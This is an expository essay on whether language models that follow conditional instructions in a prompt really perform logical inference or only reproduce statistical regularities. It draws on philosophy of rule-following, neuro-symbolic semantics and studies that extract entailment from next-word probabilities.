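# Compliance and entailment in language models: whether reproducing rule-following text amounts to executing conditional logic

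## What the question asks

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and continues it. Users often give these programs conditional instructions, such as "if P, output A, otherwise output B", and the programs often produce the correct output. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what this success shows. The model may have evaluated P and drawn the conclusion that follows from it, or it may have produced the kind of text that usually comes after such an instruction, which matched the rule only for that reason.

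Even a simple rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat" shows the difficulty. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave this rule to three models and examined what happened inside them. They observe that a model could answer correctly by testing the number and picking the word in two separable steps, or with the two steps tangled together. A system that never tests the number could also answer correctly.

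### Three systems that pass one test

Suppose a tester tries the numbers 2, 4, 7 and 9. The rule requires cat, cat, dog, dog, and three imaginary systems all give those answers.

One is a lookup table. Its builder typed in four entries (2 cat, 4 cat, 7 dog, 9 dog) and had it print "cat" for anything else. Another system prints "dog" for odd numbers and "cat" for even ones. Oddness has nothing to do with the rule, but among these four numbers the odd ones happen to be the ones greater than 5. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut: it predicts the right answer in the data at hand without being what the rule mentions. The remaining system compares the number with 5 and chooses the word accordingly. Further inputs bring out the differences:

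| Input | Lookup table | Odd/even shortcut | Comparison with 5 | What the input reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cat | cat | cat | nothing |
| 3 | cat | dog | cat | the shortcut |
| 8 | cat | cat | dog | the comparison |
| 11 | cat | dog | dog | the lookup table |

The tester would learn nothing new from another thousand trials on 0, 2, 4, 7 and 9. Each system can print only two words, so no single number can tell all three systems apart, but any two of 3, 8 and 11 can. A tester who added only 3 would rule out the shortcut but not the lookup table, whose default answer happens to be correct for 3.

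Some differences are harder to expose. If the builder extends the table to every whole number from 0 to 999, only an input outside that set, such as 1,000, can distinguish it from the comparison. A system that checks for "greater than 5" and one that checks for "at least 6" give the same answer for every whole number but differ at 5.5. A system that subtracts 5 and checks the sign of the result gives the same answer on every input as one that compares the numbers digit by digit, so someone would have to look at the mechanism to tell them apart. In *The Rule-Following Problem Problem and Its Solution*, the logician Hintikka compares acting in accordance with a rule to tracing a curve through an experimenter's measurements, since a person can have the whole curve on paper and still not know which mathematical function it represents.

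### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, known as the context, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, writes this as a function

$$\kappa_\theta : V^{\le L} \to \Delta(V)$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary of tokens, $L$ is the length of the longest context the model accepts, $V^{\le L}$ is the set of all contexts up to that length, and $\Delta(V)$ is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are written $\theta$. For a prompt that states the dog/cat rule and ends with "Number: 7 Output:", the function might assign probability 0.97 to "dog", 0.02 to "cat" and 0.01 to all other tokens combined. The program picks a token, adds it to the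 context and applies the same function again.

Engineers usually set the parameters in two stages. In the first, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. In the second, the model produces whole answers, people or programs score them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. This second stage is called reinforcement learning, and Højer notes that developers now use it to encourage models to write out long passages of working. Nobody writes in a command to compare two numbers at either stage. If a trained model does compare 7 with 5, the adjustments happened to produce that comparison.

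The formula also fits all three imaginary systems, since each gives probability 1 to the word it prints and 0 to every other word. Knowing that a system maps contexts to next-token probabilities is therefore not enough to determine whether it works like the lookup table, the shortcut or the comparison.

### Entailment, inference and compliance

An instruction such as "output dog" is neither true nor false, so the dog/cat rule needs a small rewording before logic applies to it: if the number is greater than 5, the required output is dog; otherwise, the required output is cat. Two classical patterns of argument then apply. In modus ponens, we infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. For example, the number is 7, which is greater than 5, so the required output is dog. In modus tollens, we infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". For example, the required output is not dog, so the number is not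 greater than 5.

"If P then Q" does not by itself let us infer P from Q. The dog/cat rule allows this inference only because its "otherwise" clause assigns cat to every number that fails the condition, so dog is the required answer only when the number is greater than 5.

Such arguments are good because their premises entail their conclusions. *A Simple Generative Model of Logical Reasoning and Statistical Learning* (2023) gives the textbook definition of entailment: a set of statements entails a conclusion if and only if the conclusion is true in every model in which all the statements are true. "Model" here is the logician's word for an interpretation, a way of settling what is true, not a language model. Two simple statements P and Q have four interpretations. Only one makes both "if P then Q" and P true, and it also makes Q true, so the premises entail Q. Two interpretations make both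 "if P then Q" and Q true, but P is false in one of them, so those premises do not entail P.

Entailment holds between statements whether or not anyone thinks of them, and explaining what it could mean for a network of numbers takes further work. Inference, in the logician's sense, is a process in which a system starts from premises and arrives at a conclusion. We judge a deductive inference by whether its premises entail its conclusion. Engineers also use "inference" in the statistical sense, which Højer prefers, to mean passing from sample data to a generalization. In machine learning, this usually amounts to prediction. The dispute over conditional rules concerns the logician's sense.

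Compliance is the simplest of the three notions. A system complies with a rule when its outputs agree with what the rule requires, however it produced them. The lookup table complies on 2, 4, 7 and 9 without inferring anything from the rule. Conversely, a system that misreads a 7 as a 1, compares 1 with 5 and prints "cat" has reasoned correctly from a false premise but failed to comply. People disagree about whether a system also executes the conditional, and much of the disagreement is over what it would have to do to count as executing it.

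### Three things called "the rule"

Discussions of this subject use the word "rule" for at least three things. The first is a rule that a prompt states, or in-context rule, such as the dog/cat sentence. The second is a regularity that the training data follow although no prompt states it. For example, English writers put "an" before a vowel sound, and a model trained on their text will mostly do the same. The third is a law of logic, such as modus ponens.

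Editing the prompt shows how much these differ. Suppose the prompt now reads "if the number is greater than 5, output cat, otherwise dog". The edit reverses the in-context rule but leaves the regularities in the training data unchanged, because training is over. Modus ponens is also unchanged, and applying it to the new rule leads from 7 to cat. If the training text had contained thousands of copies of the original dog/cat rule, a model might still print "dog" after 7, following the pattern in its training data and violating the prompt.

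Wittgenstein drew a related contrast between a statute book and an anthropologist's account of how a nation deals with thieves. The two books might describe the same conduct, but Child (2024) explains in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game* that a judge uses the statutes as rules, whereas the anthropologist records regularities.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

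Philosophers distinguished fitting a rule from being guided by it long before language models existed. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two grammars of English, one in the style of the old Latin grammarians and one a streamlined version by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Their rules differ, but the grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning they pick out exactly the same infinite set of sentences as well formed. The boys in one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, the boys in another learn it from the second, and all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys because both describe it truly, but each guides only the boys who learned from it, because guidance is causal. Native English speakers also fit both grammars, though they are guided by neither.

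For Quine, a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows it and can state it. He was arguing against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers implicitly have one particular set of rules in mind, even though they cannot state it. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could favour one set of unconscious rules over another that yields the same sentences. He answered that it would have to come from speakers' other dispositions, such as their readiness to accept some inferences and not others. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these arguments, but he disagrees with it.

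A language model easily meets half of Quine's standard, because the rule is in the prompt and the model can repeat it on request, whether or not the repetition has any bearing on the next "dog". The other half, cause and effect, is much harder to establish. But researchers can test for it in a way Quine's grammarian could not, by altering an internal state of an openly available network and seeing whether the answer changes.

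Sellars (1954), in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, had already argued that conforming to a rule and obeying it are not the only two possibilities. In his terms, a person conforms to a rule by doing A in circumstances C, however he comes to do it. A person obeys a rule by doing A with the intention of meeting the demands of a system of rules he has in mind. Sellars reasoned that learning a first language cannot consist in learning to obey its rules, because the learner would need a second language to understand those rules, a third to understand the rules of the second, and so on. But conformity alone seems insufficient, because it would make the fit between speech and grammar an accident.

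Sellars's solution was a middle category, pattern-governed behaviour. A bee returning from a clover field makes each turn and wiggle because of that movement's place in the dance, although the bee has no idea of the dance as a whole. This is possible because bees whose wiring produced the dance survived better and passed the wiring on to their descendants. Sellars thought learning could work similarly within one lifetime, with reward in place of natural selection. He applied this to inference. At the pattern-governed level, learning to infer is learning to respond to one pattern of signs by forming another, where a logician could state the relation between the two as a rule. Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes a later definition, from a 1974 essay, in which the behaviour shows a pattern because the tendency to produce it "has been selectively reinforced".

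Sellars's middle grade clearly resembles the training of a language model, but it doesn't fully settle the dog/cat case. If engineers had trained both the odd/even system and the comparing system by rewarding correct answers on 2, 4, 7 and 9, both would be pattern-governed, since training reinforced the answers they give. Yet they would have learned different patterns while earning every reward. The category excludes behavior that fits a pattern by accident, but it doesn't determine which pattern governs the behavior.

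Philosophers also disagree about what obeying a rule adds to conforming to it. Child describes a parrot or a machine that produces "2, 4, 6, 8" and continues correctly through "1000, 1002". The sounds conform to the rule "add 2", but the parrot has no sense that 1002 is right and 1004 would be wrong. A person who follows the rule writes 1002 because the rule requires it. Unlike Quine, Child doesn't require a rule-follower to be able to state the rules. A chess player who can't state them may still follow them, provided that she treats some moves as allowed and others as not. Saul Kripke's imaginary sceptic goes further and doubts that any fact about a person settles which rule that person was following (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022).

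### Why the answer matters in practice

Companies' instructions to their models are full of conditionals. Thavarasa and Sukumar list typical examples: refuse if the request asks for medical advice and otherwise answer; send the user to billing if the message mentions a refund and otherwise to support; flag an order if its total exceeds the limit and otherwise approve it. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests how well models follow instructions when they work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. It draws on about 100 real-world instructions and has a category for conditional constraints, which apply only under stated circumstances. Safety policies have the same form. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, separates hard rules that no user or developer can override from defaults that can be overridden. If a user asks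 for help making a bomb, the hard safety rules take priority. If a user asks for a mocking "roast", the request generally prevails over the lower-ranking policy against abuse.

Developers check such rules on a few cases and then rely on them in many others. Suppose a shop sets its limit at 500 dollars and tests twenty orders, and only the orders above the limit happen to contain many items. A system that flags long lists of items would pass all twenty tests but approve an order for a single 900-dollar watch. The twenty correct answers are good evidence about the next order only if the shop has reason to think, from the design of the test or from inspecting the system, that the system based them on the order total.

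### Four views

Højer argues that a model that complies with a rule reproduces statistical regularities from its training data, without an explicit logical mechanism behind the output. Another view is that pattern matching can itself be a way of inferring. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) supports this view by arguing that people, like language models, rely on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. Others hold that a model executes the dog/cat rule if its internal states cause one another in the right order, with one state depending on whether the number is greater than 5 and then determining the word. Still others think that inference requires understanding or answerability to norms, for instance that whoever infers must take the premises to support the conclusion.

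## How entailment is defined for a neural network

Entailment is a relation between statements, but a neural network contains only numbers. Researchers must therefore decide which statements those numbers represent before they can ask whether the network conforms to what a rule entails. One approach assigns statements to the network's internal states. Another sets conditions only on the probabilities the network gives to its outputs. Both approaches need statements that can be true or false, which is a problem because most instructions to language models are commands.

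### Commands and truth

In the late 1930s, the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen drew attention to arguments such as "Keep your promises; this is one of your promises; therefore, keep it." The argument looks valid, but logicians define validity in terms of truth, and "keep your promises" is neither true nor false. It seems that we must give up either the argument or the definition. Philosophers call this Jørgensen's dilemma.

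The usual solution is to replace the command with a statement about which output complies, as with the dog/cat rule earlier. This statement, together with the facts that the number is 7 and that 7 is greater than 5, entails that the complying output is "dog". The premises and conclusion are all true or false, so the ordinary definition of entailment applies. This also works for foolish or harmful commands, because the conclusion is only about which output complies, not what anyone ought to do.

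Drawing the conclusion also differs from producing the output. Someone can accept that "dog" is the complying output and write "cat" out of spite without making a logical mistake. A program that prints "dog" has only printed a word, so an observer who wants to compare it with the conclusion has to treat the word as standing for the statement "the complying output is 'dog'".

### From network states to interpretations

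Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with formal logic, have built rules into networks for decades, but they have defined success differently. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) proposed a single definition that covers many of these methods.

The definition begins with the state of the network, the list of its neurons' current values. In the simplest networks, every value is 0 or 1. To update a neuron, the network multiplies the value of each neuron feeding into it by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. The new value is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

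A map, written $i$, then assigns each state a set of interpretations. The most common choice pairs each neuron with one simple statement and treats 1 as true and 0 as false. The map gives a set rather than a single interpretation because a network with neurons for only A and B leaves the truth of every other statement open. Hidden neurons help with the computation but don't represent anything, so the map ignores their values.

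Only some states count. A network may pass through many states on its way to the ones where it stays or to which it keeps returning. Odense and d'Avila Garcez write $X_{\inf}$ for the set of these final states. Since there may be several, the definition also needs an aggregation function, $\mathrm{Agg}$, to combine their interpretations into one set:

$$\mathcal{M}_N = \mathrm{Agg}(\{\, i(x) : x \in X_{\inf} \,\})$$

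In practice, $\mathrm{Agg}$ is either a union or an intersection. Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the union with a network of two neurons, A and B, that ends up alternating forever between (0,0) and (1,1). They compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers see flip between two equally good readings. The union of the two states' interpretations contains every interpretation in which A and B are both true or both false. These are exactly the models of the rule "A if and only if B". (A model of a set of rules is an interpretation in which all the rules are true.) An intersection would be wrong here because no interpretation makes A both true and false.

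The two definitions follow. Let $L$ be a set of rules and $\mathcal{M}_L$ the set of its models.

- The network N is a **neural model** of $L$ if $\mathcal{M}_N$ is not empty and $\mathcal{M}_N \subseteq \mathcal{M}_L$.
- N is a **semantic encoding** of $L$ if it is a neural model of $L$ and, for every set of statements $L'$, $L$ entails $L'$ if and only if $\mathcal{M}_N \subseteq \mathcal{M}_{L'}$.

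If $\mathcal{M}_N$ were allowed to be empty, a network with contradictory final states would be a neural model of everything, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

The first definition implies half of the second. If N is a neural model of $L$, then every interpretation in $\mathcal{M}_N$ makes $L$ true, and so makes true everything $L$ entails. However, a neural model can also make statements true that do not follow from $L$, which the definition of a semantic encoding rules out.

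### A network with four neurons

Odense and d'Avila Garcez give a small example with two rules, "C if A" and "C if B", and one fact, "A". The network has one neuron each for A, B and C, plus a hidden neuron h.

Neurons A and B have no inputs. A has a bias of 1, so its value is 1 after every update, which represents the fact. B has a bias of −1, so its value is 0 after every update. Neuron h receives A and B, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. Its total is A + B − 1, which reaches zero if at least one of A and B is 1. Neuron C receives h with weight 1 and also has a bias of −1, so it copies the previous value of h.

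Suppose the network starts with A and h at 0 and with B and C at 1. All the neurons update at once, using the values from the line before:

| Update | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first update, A and B take the values that their biases dictate. B was 1 at the start, so h becomes 1. But h was 0 at the start, so C drops to 0. In the second update, C picks up the new value of h and returns to 1. Nothing changes after that. The network reaches this same state from all sixteen possible starting states, so $\mathcal{M}_N$ contains the interpretation in which A is true, B is false and C is true, and no other. (The example has no statements besides these three.)

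Whether this network encodes the rules depends on what they entail, which depends on the logic. In classical logic, the rules have two models. A must be true because it is a fact, and C must be true because of A, but B can be either true or false. The network represents one of these models, so it is a neural model of the rules. B is true in the other model, so the rules do not entail "not B". But the network's only settled state makes "not B" true, so the network is not a semantic encoding of the rules.

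Logic programmers, whose programs are lists of such rules, read them differently. They count a statement as true only if it is a fact or some rule supports it. To find the true statements, they can start with nothing, add the facts, then add whatever the rules support until there is nothing left to add. Here, this yields A, then A and C, and then stops. The result is called the least model, because no smaller set of true statements satisfies the rules. Nothing supports B, so B is false. People read railway timetables the same way, assuming that no train runs at 3 a.m. if none is listed. On this reading, the rules have only one model, which the network represents, so the network is a semantic encoding.

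Adding a connection from B to itself with weight 1 reverses both results. B's total is then B − 1, and B keeps its starting value. The network therefore has two settled states, one for each value of B.

| Network | Settled values of A, B, C | Classical logic | Least-model reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 1 | neural model only | semantic encoding |
| B keeps its starting value | 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1 | semantic encoding | neither |

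The choice of reading also matters for ordinary prompts. If a shop's instruction is "flag the order if its total exceeds 500 dollars", with no "otherwise", classical logic doesn't determine whether a 20-dollar order should be flagged. The shop almost certainly expects no flag, which is the least-model reading. A tester has to choose a reading before grading answers about small orders.

### What compliance leaves open

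A network that always complies with a set of rules meets the weaker of the two conditions, but it also meets that condition for many other sets of rules. Under classical logic, the original four-neuron network is a neural model of "C if A", "A if C", "A or B", and "exactly one of A and B is true". Its settled state agrees with all of them, so this agreement does not establish which rules the network encodes.

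A semantic encoding narrows this down. If one network encodes two sets of rules under the same logic, map and aggregation function, each set entails exactly the statements that are true throughout $\mathcal{M}_N$, so the two sets have the same consequences. They may still be worded differently, as "greater than 5" and "at least 6" are for whole numbers, and no semantic encoding can distinguish between them.

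Sometimes the two conditions coincide. Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove that a network computes a yes/no condition on its inputs exactly when it semantically encodes the matching "if and only if" sentence. The dog/cat rule has an "otherwise" clause, so it determines the output for every number, and a network that complied with it for every number would encode it. In practice, though, testers try a handful of numbers, and the odd/even shortcut entails the same answers as the rule for 2, 4, 7 and 9.

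Even the stronger condition does not require a network to derive the conclusion from the premises. Suppose a network has no connections, and its biases alone fix A at 1, B at 0 and C at 1. It settles into the same values as the original network, so on the least-model reading it is an equally good semantic encoding of "C if A", "C if B" and "A", even though its C does not depend on A. The difference appears only if someone removes the fact "A" by changing A's bias to −1, after which C goes to 0 in the original network but stays at 1 in the unconnected one.

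Two updates of the original network also always give the result of applying the rules once to the statements that were true before, though the definition does not require this. Odense and d'Avila Garcez show that this kind of step-by-step match, together with some conditions about settling, is sufficient for a semantic encoding. It isn't necessary, because the unconnected network meets the definition without it.

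### Rules that arrive in the prompt

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, turns a context into probabilities for the next token in a single pass, rather than settling into a stable state as the four-neuron network does. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) explains that for feed-forward networks such as transformers, the relevant states are pairs of inputs and outputs.

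The paper's example is a network that looks at two images of handwritten digits and decides whether the first digit is smaller than the second. One input and its output fix the truth of "smaller than" for those two images only. The answers therefore have to be aggregated by intersection, which combines them into one interpretation covering every pair of images. The same method suits the dog/cat rule, where the answer "dog" to the number 7 fixes one statement and the answers to all numbers together fix one interpretation.

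A second difference from the small network is where the rule comes from. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe several ways to put a rule into a network. Engineers can set the weights by hand or train the network with a penalty for breaking the rule. Sometimes the architecture guarantees the rule whatever the weights are. For instance, if the last step selects the highest-scoring label, the network satisfies "exactly one label applies" even before training. In all these cases, the rule is in the network before any input arrives. An in-context rule is instead part of the input, and the weights are the same whether the prompt contains the dog/cat rule or its reverse.

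d'Avila Garcez and Odense do not define this case, but their terms extend to it. Fix the part of the prompt that states a rule $r$, and let the rest of the prompt vary. What remains is a function from numbers to words, which we can call $N_r$. Let $L_r$ be the statement of which outputs comply with $r$, together with the relevant facts of arithmetic. The requirement then covers a whole family of rules:

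$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ in the family, } N_r \text{ is a semantic encoding of } L_r$$

The map from outputs to statements has to stay the same for the whole family. Otherwise, a model that ignored the prompt and printed "dog" for every number above 5 could pass on the reversed rule too, if the tester simply decided that "dog" now stood for "the complying output is cat". With a fixed map, this model encodes the original rule but is not even a neural model of the reversed one. (If there are no restrictions on the map at all, almost any network can count as encoding almost any rules.)

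Incomplete rules cause a further difficulty. The instruction "if the number is greater than 5, output dog" requires nothing for the number 3, but a language model has to print something. Suppose it always prints "cat", and the tester takes this to mean that only "cat" complies. The model then resembles the four-neuron network with its "not B", because on the classical reading it makes true a statement that does not follow from the rule. The model could avoid this only if the tester decided what kind of output leaves the question open, such as similar probabilities for several words.

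Stating a rule in the prompt also supplies premises that can entail the correct answer. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that training examples, treated as a list of facts, give no logical reason to prefer one label over another for an unseen input. Networks generalize by treating similar inputs alike, which is a statistical assumption rather than a law of logic. The examples "2 cat, 4 cat, 7 dog, 9 dog" entail nothing about 8, but the dog/cat rule, together with the fact that 8 is greater than 5, entails that the complying output is "dog". A model with the rule in its prompt may therefore have deduced its answer for 8, which a model given only the examples could not have done.

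Odense and d'Avila Garcez also conclude, from earlier work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, that any transformer that gives yes/no answers is a semantic encoding of some sentence in first-order logic extended with a majority quantifier, which means "for more than half of the positions". For example, over texts of three tokens, each an "a" or a "b", the sentence "more than half of the tokens are b" has the models abb, bab, bba and bbb. Every such transformer therefore encodes a sentence about the tokens in its input, and can compute in one pass only what this logic can express. The result does not settle whether, for a particular trained model, encoding that sentence amounts to reading a rule and applying it.

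Both definitions are all or nothing, but real models rarely satisfy a rule perfectly. The framework therefore includes fidelity measures, which score how close a network comes on a scale from 0 to 1. One measure is the probability that the network's output satisfies the rule. In an example from d'Avila Garcez and Odense, a network gives three statements the probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and the rule requires the first two to be true and the third to be false. The fidelity is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192. A fidelity of 1 means, by definition, that the network is a neural model of the rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez note that ordinary test accuracy is also a fidelity measure, so even a perfect score on a benchmark of rules would establish only the weaker condition, and only for the inputs in the benchmark.

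### Conditions on output probabilities

Højer works with output probabilities alone and needs no map from internal states. He defines two properties, which he calls invariances.

The first is inferential invariance. Take a rule of logic $r$, such as modus ponens, and all pairs $(x, y)$ in which $y$ follows from the context $x$ by that rule. A model has inferential invariance for $r$ if it always gives the conclusion a probability of at least $1 - \delta_r$, where $\delta_r$ is a small number:

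$$\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r$$

The second is transformation invariance. Let $T$ be a group of changes to the context that preserve its logic. The model's output probabilities should barely move when someone makes such a change:

$$V_T\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T \quad \text{for every } t \text{ in } T$$

Here $V_T$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each token. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Højer also requires inferential invariance to hold under the changes in $T$.

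Suppose a model receives the dog/cat rule and the number 7 in three versions and gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Prompt | dog | cat | other tokens | Distance from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| "Output cat, unless the number is greater than 5, in which case output dog" | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Original wording plus a sentence about the weather | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

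For the last row, the distance is half of 0.35 + 0.33 + 0.02, which is 0.35. The smallest $\epsilon_T$ that works across the three prompts is therefore 0.35. The original wording alone would allow a $\delta_r$ of 0.03, but the weather sentence raises it to 0.38. If the program always prints the most probable word, it prints "dog" all three times and complies perfectly, so the printed answers don't show the instability that the two measures detect.

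Neither transformation invariance nor inferential invariance is sufficient alone. A program that prints "dog" after every prompt has perfect transformation invariance but fails when the number is 3. Inferential invariance constrains the model only when a conclusion follows. Given "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", a model might assign 0.95 to "it rained", which does not follow, and the measure would not detect the error. The same gap separates a neural model from a semantic encoding, and one could close it similarly, by adding a second condition that prevents the model from treating invalid conclusions as valid.

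The threshold also works better for short answers than for long ones. If a conclusion takes ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.98, the whole conclusion has a probability of about 0.82. When several wordings are equally correct, the model divides the probability among them, so all of them may fall well short of 1. The dog/cat prompt avoids both problems because it prescribes a single word. Højer regards the measures as indicators of how stable a model's predictions are and denies that a good score would show that the model reasons.

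### Entailment from next-word probabilities

Another definition connects entailment with probabilities more directly. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that the probabilities an ideal language model assigns to texts can be used to determine which sentences entail which, provided that the people who wrote the texts follow certain principles. An ideal model is one that has learned the exact probability of every text.

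Their simplest case assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then a sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ if and only if

$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

that is, if "x, then y" is exactly as probable as "x, then x". A tiny language shows why. It has two sentences, "John has a cat" and "John has two cats", where the first means at least one cat. Speakers can also stop talking, which is always allowed. A third of them believe that John has no cats, a third that he has one, and a third that he has two.

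Only the two-cat speakers say "John has two cats". Each time they speak, they choose one of three options with equal probability. The text "John has two cats. John has a cat." therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, and so does "John has two cats" said twice. The probabilities are equal, and "John has two cats" does entail "John has a cat".

In the other direction, they differ. "John has a cat. John has two cats." again has a probability of 1/27, or about 0.04. But the one-cat speakers can also say "John has a cat" twice, which raises the probability of the repetition to 13/108, or about 0.12. The difference comes entirely from speakers who believe the first sentence and not the second. If there are no such speakers, the first sentence entails the second. (The proof assumes that every possible state of belief occurs among the speakers.)

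Real people do not pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for what they call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. In the model, a sentence becomes more probable the more new information it gives the listener and less probable the more effort it costs. With \$ for the end of the text, $x$ entails $y$ if and only if

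$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

The right-hand side measures how willing speakers are to repeat $y$ right after saying it, when it adds no information. The left-hand side measures how willing they are to say $y$ after $x$. If $x$ entails $y$, then $y$ adds no information after $x$ either, so their willingness depends only on the effort of saying $y$ in both cases, and the two sides match.

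These theorems show that the statistics of text contain a great deal of logical information, but they do not show how a model would use it. Any system with the right probabilities satisfies the equations, including an enormous lookup table, and the researcher combines the four probabilities and draws the conclusion about entailment. Nobody could obtain the probabilities by counting, either. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a test on four-word sentences would need about $10^{10}$ sentences of text, roughly the size of the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Ten-word sentences would need about ten million times as much.

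Trained models can estimate the probability of sentences they have never seen, so they can still be tested. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested several families of models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2. Their score is the logarithm of the equation's left-hand side minus the logarithm of its right-hand side. In theory, it is close to 0 if $x$ entails $y$ and higher if it does not. They calculated it for sentence pairs from existing datasets, which people had labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second.

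The score separated the two kinds of pairs better than chance, though far from perfectly. However, entailed sentences tended to score higher than the others, which is the opposite of what the theorem predicts. The reversed test worked better for models that predicted text better, and it improved during one model's training, with a sharp rise after about a billion tokens. The models had evidently learned something related to entailment, but not in the form the theorem describes.

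The original test did better than the reversed one on sentence pairs built around "and" and "or", an exception that bears on logical rules. The other special sets covered "all" and "some", numbers, passive sentences and sentences such as "she gave him the book", but no set was devoted to "if".

To explain the reversal, Merrill and colleagues examined the assumption about speakers. They searched books, news, encyclopedia articles, reviews and online answers for sentences that the preceding five sentences already entail. Gricean speakers should produce fewer than 1 such sentence in 10,000, but the researchers found about 20 to 190, depending on the source. They suggest that people often state what already follows in order to explain something, and that a better theory of explanation might predict the reversed test. In a textbook's worked example, which states a rule, gives a case and then spells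 out the answer, the rule and the case already entail the answer.

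## The view that models only reproduce regularities

Højer denies that a model reasons, even when its predictions are stable, and bases this on how models work and how engineers train them. He draws on the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1948 described a source of text as a process that chooses each symbol with probabilities that generally depend on the preceding symbols. A language model is such a source, and it uses the same function at every step. So if "sat" is the most probable word after "The cat", a program that always picks the most probable word produces the same text whether it starts from "The cat" or "The cat sat". Højer holds that such a system could enforce only the logic of its data.

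The best-known statement of this view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) On this view, a model prints "dog" after 7 because such words tend to follow such instructions, not because 7 is greater than 5. The phrase "stochastic parrots" spread widely without an agreed meaning, and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post, calls the critique refuted on some readings and still valid on others.

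*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) compares language models to n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Kambhampati calls GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, roughly a 3,001-gram model. He thinks language models are good at "universal approximate retrieval", in which they rebuild a likely completion word by word, so they can produce new text but can't guarantee an exact copy of old text. He compares testing them to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may have learned something about a candidate's reasoning when the question was new, but now they mostly learn who has practised on lists of interview questions.

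The view still has defenders. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words. In their account, an apparent conclusion is only the point where the walk stops, and larger models estimate the probabilities better but still do not evaluate anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the debate, likewise holds that these models rely heavily on statistical pattern matching rather than genuine abstraction.

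### The argument in steps

Højer writes about reasoning in general and does not number his premises. Applied to a conditional rule in a prompt, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model is a fixed function from a context of limited length to probabilities for the next token.
2. Training adjusts this function to match the data, and nothing in the training objective enforces logical implication.
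3. Any logic in the outputs is therefore an approximate regularity that comes from the data and carries no guarantee.
4. Executing a conditional requires a logical and systematic process, and an approximate match to the results of such a process is not enough.
5. A model that complies with an in-context rule has therefore reproduced a regularity and has not executed the conditional.

The fourth premise comes from the definitions of reasoning that Højer collects from the literature, most of which mention thinking "logically" and "systematically".

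### What the Markov description leaves out

The first premise is true. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any model of this kind is equivalent to a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Each state is a whole context instead of a single word. The chain can move from "The cat" to "The cat sat" or "The cat slept", and once the context is full, the oldest token drops out at each step. The proof assumes nothing about the model's internals except that its last step turns scores into probabilities.

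The result is too general to exclude logic. A computer running a theorem prover also has a finite memory, and its next step depends only on the current contents of that memory. If the memory has $n$ bits, the computer has $2^n$ possible states and moves between them with probabilities of 0 and 1, so it is a Markov chain. A programmer could give the prover the same interface as a language model, so that it reads a context of up to $L$ tokens, translates them into rules and facts, derives the required word and assigns it probability 1. This program would fit Højer's formula exactly while deriving every answer by logic.

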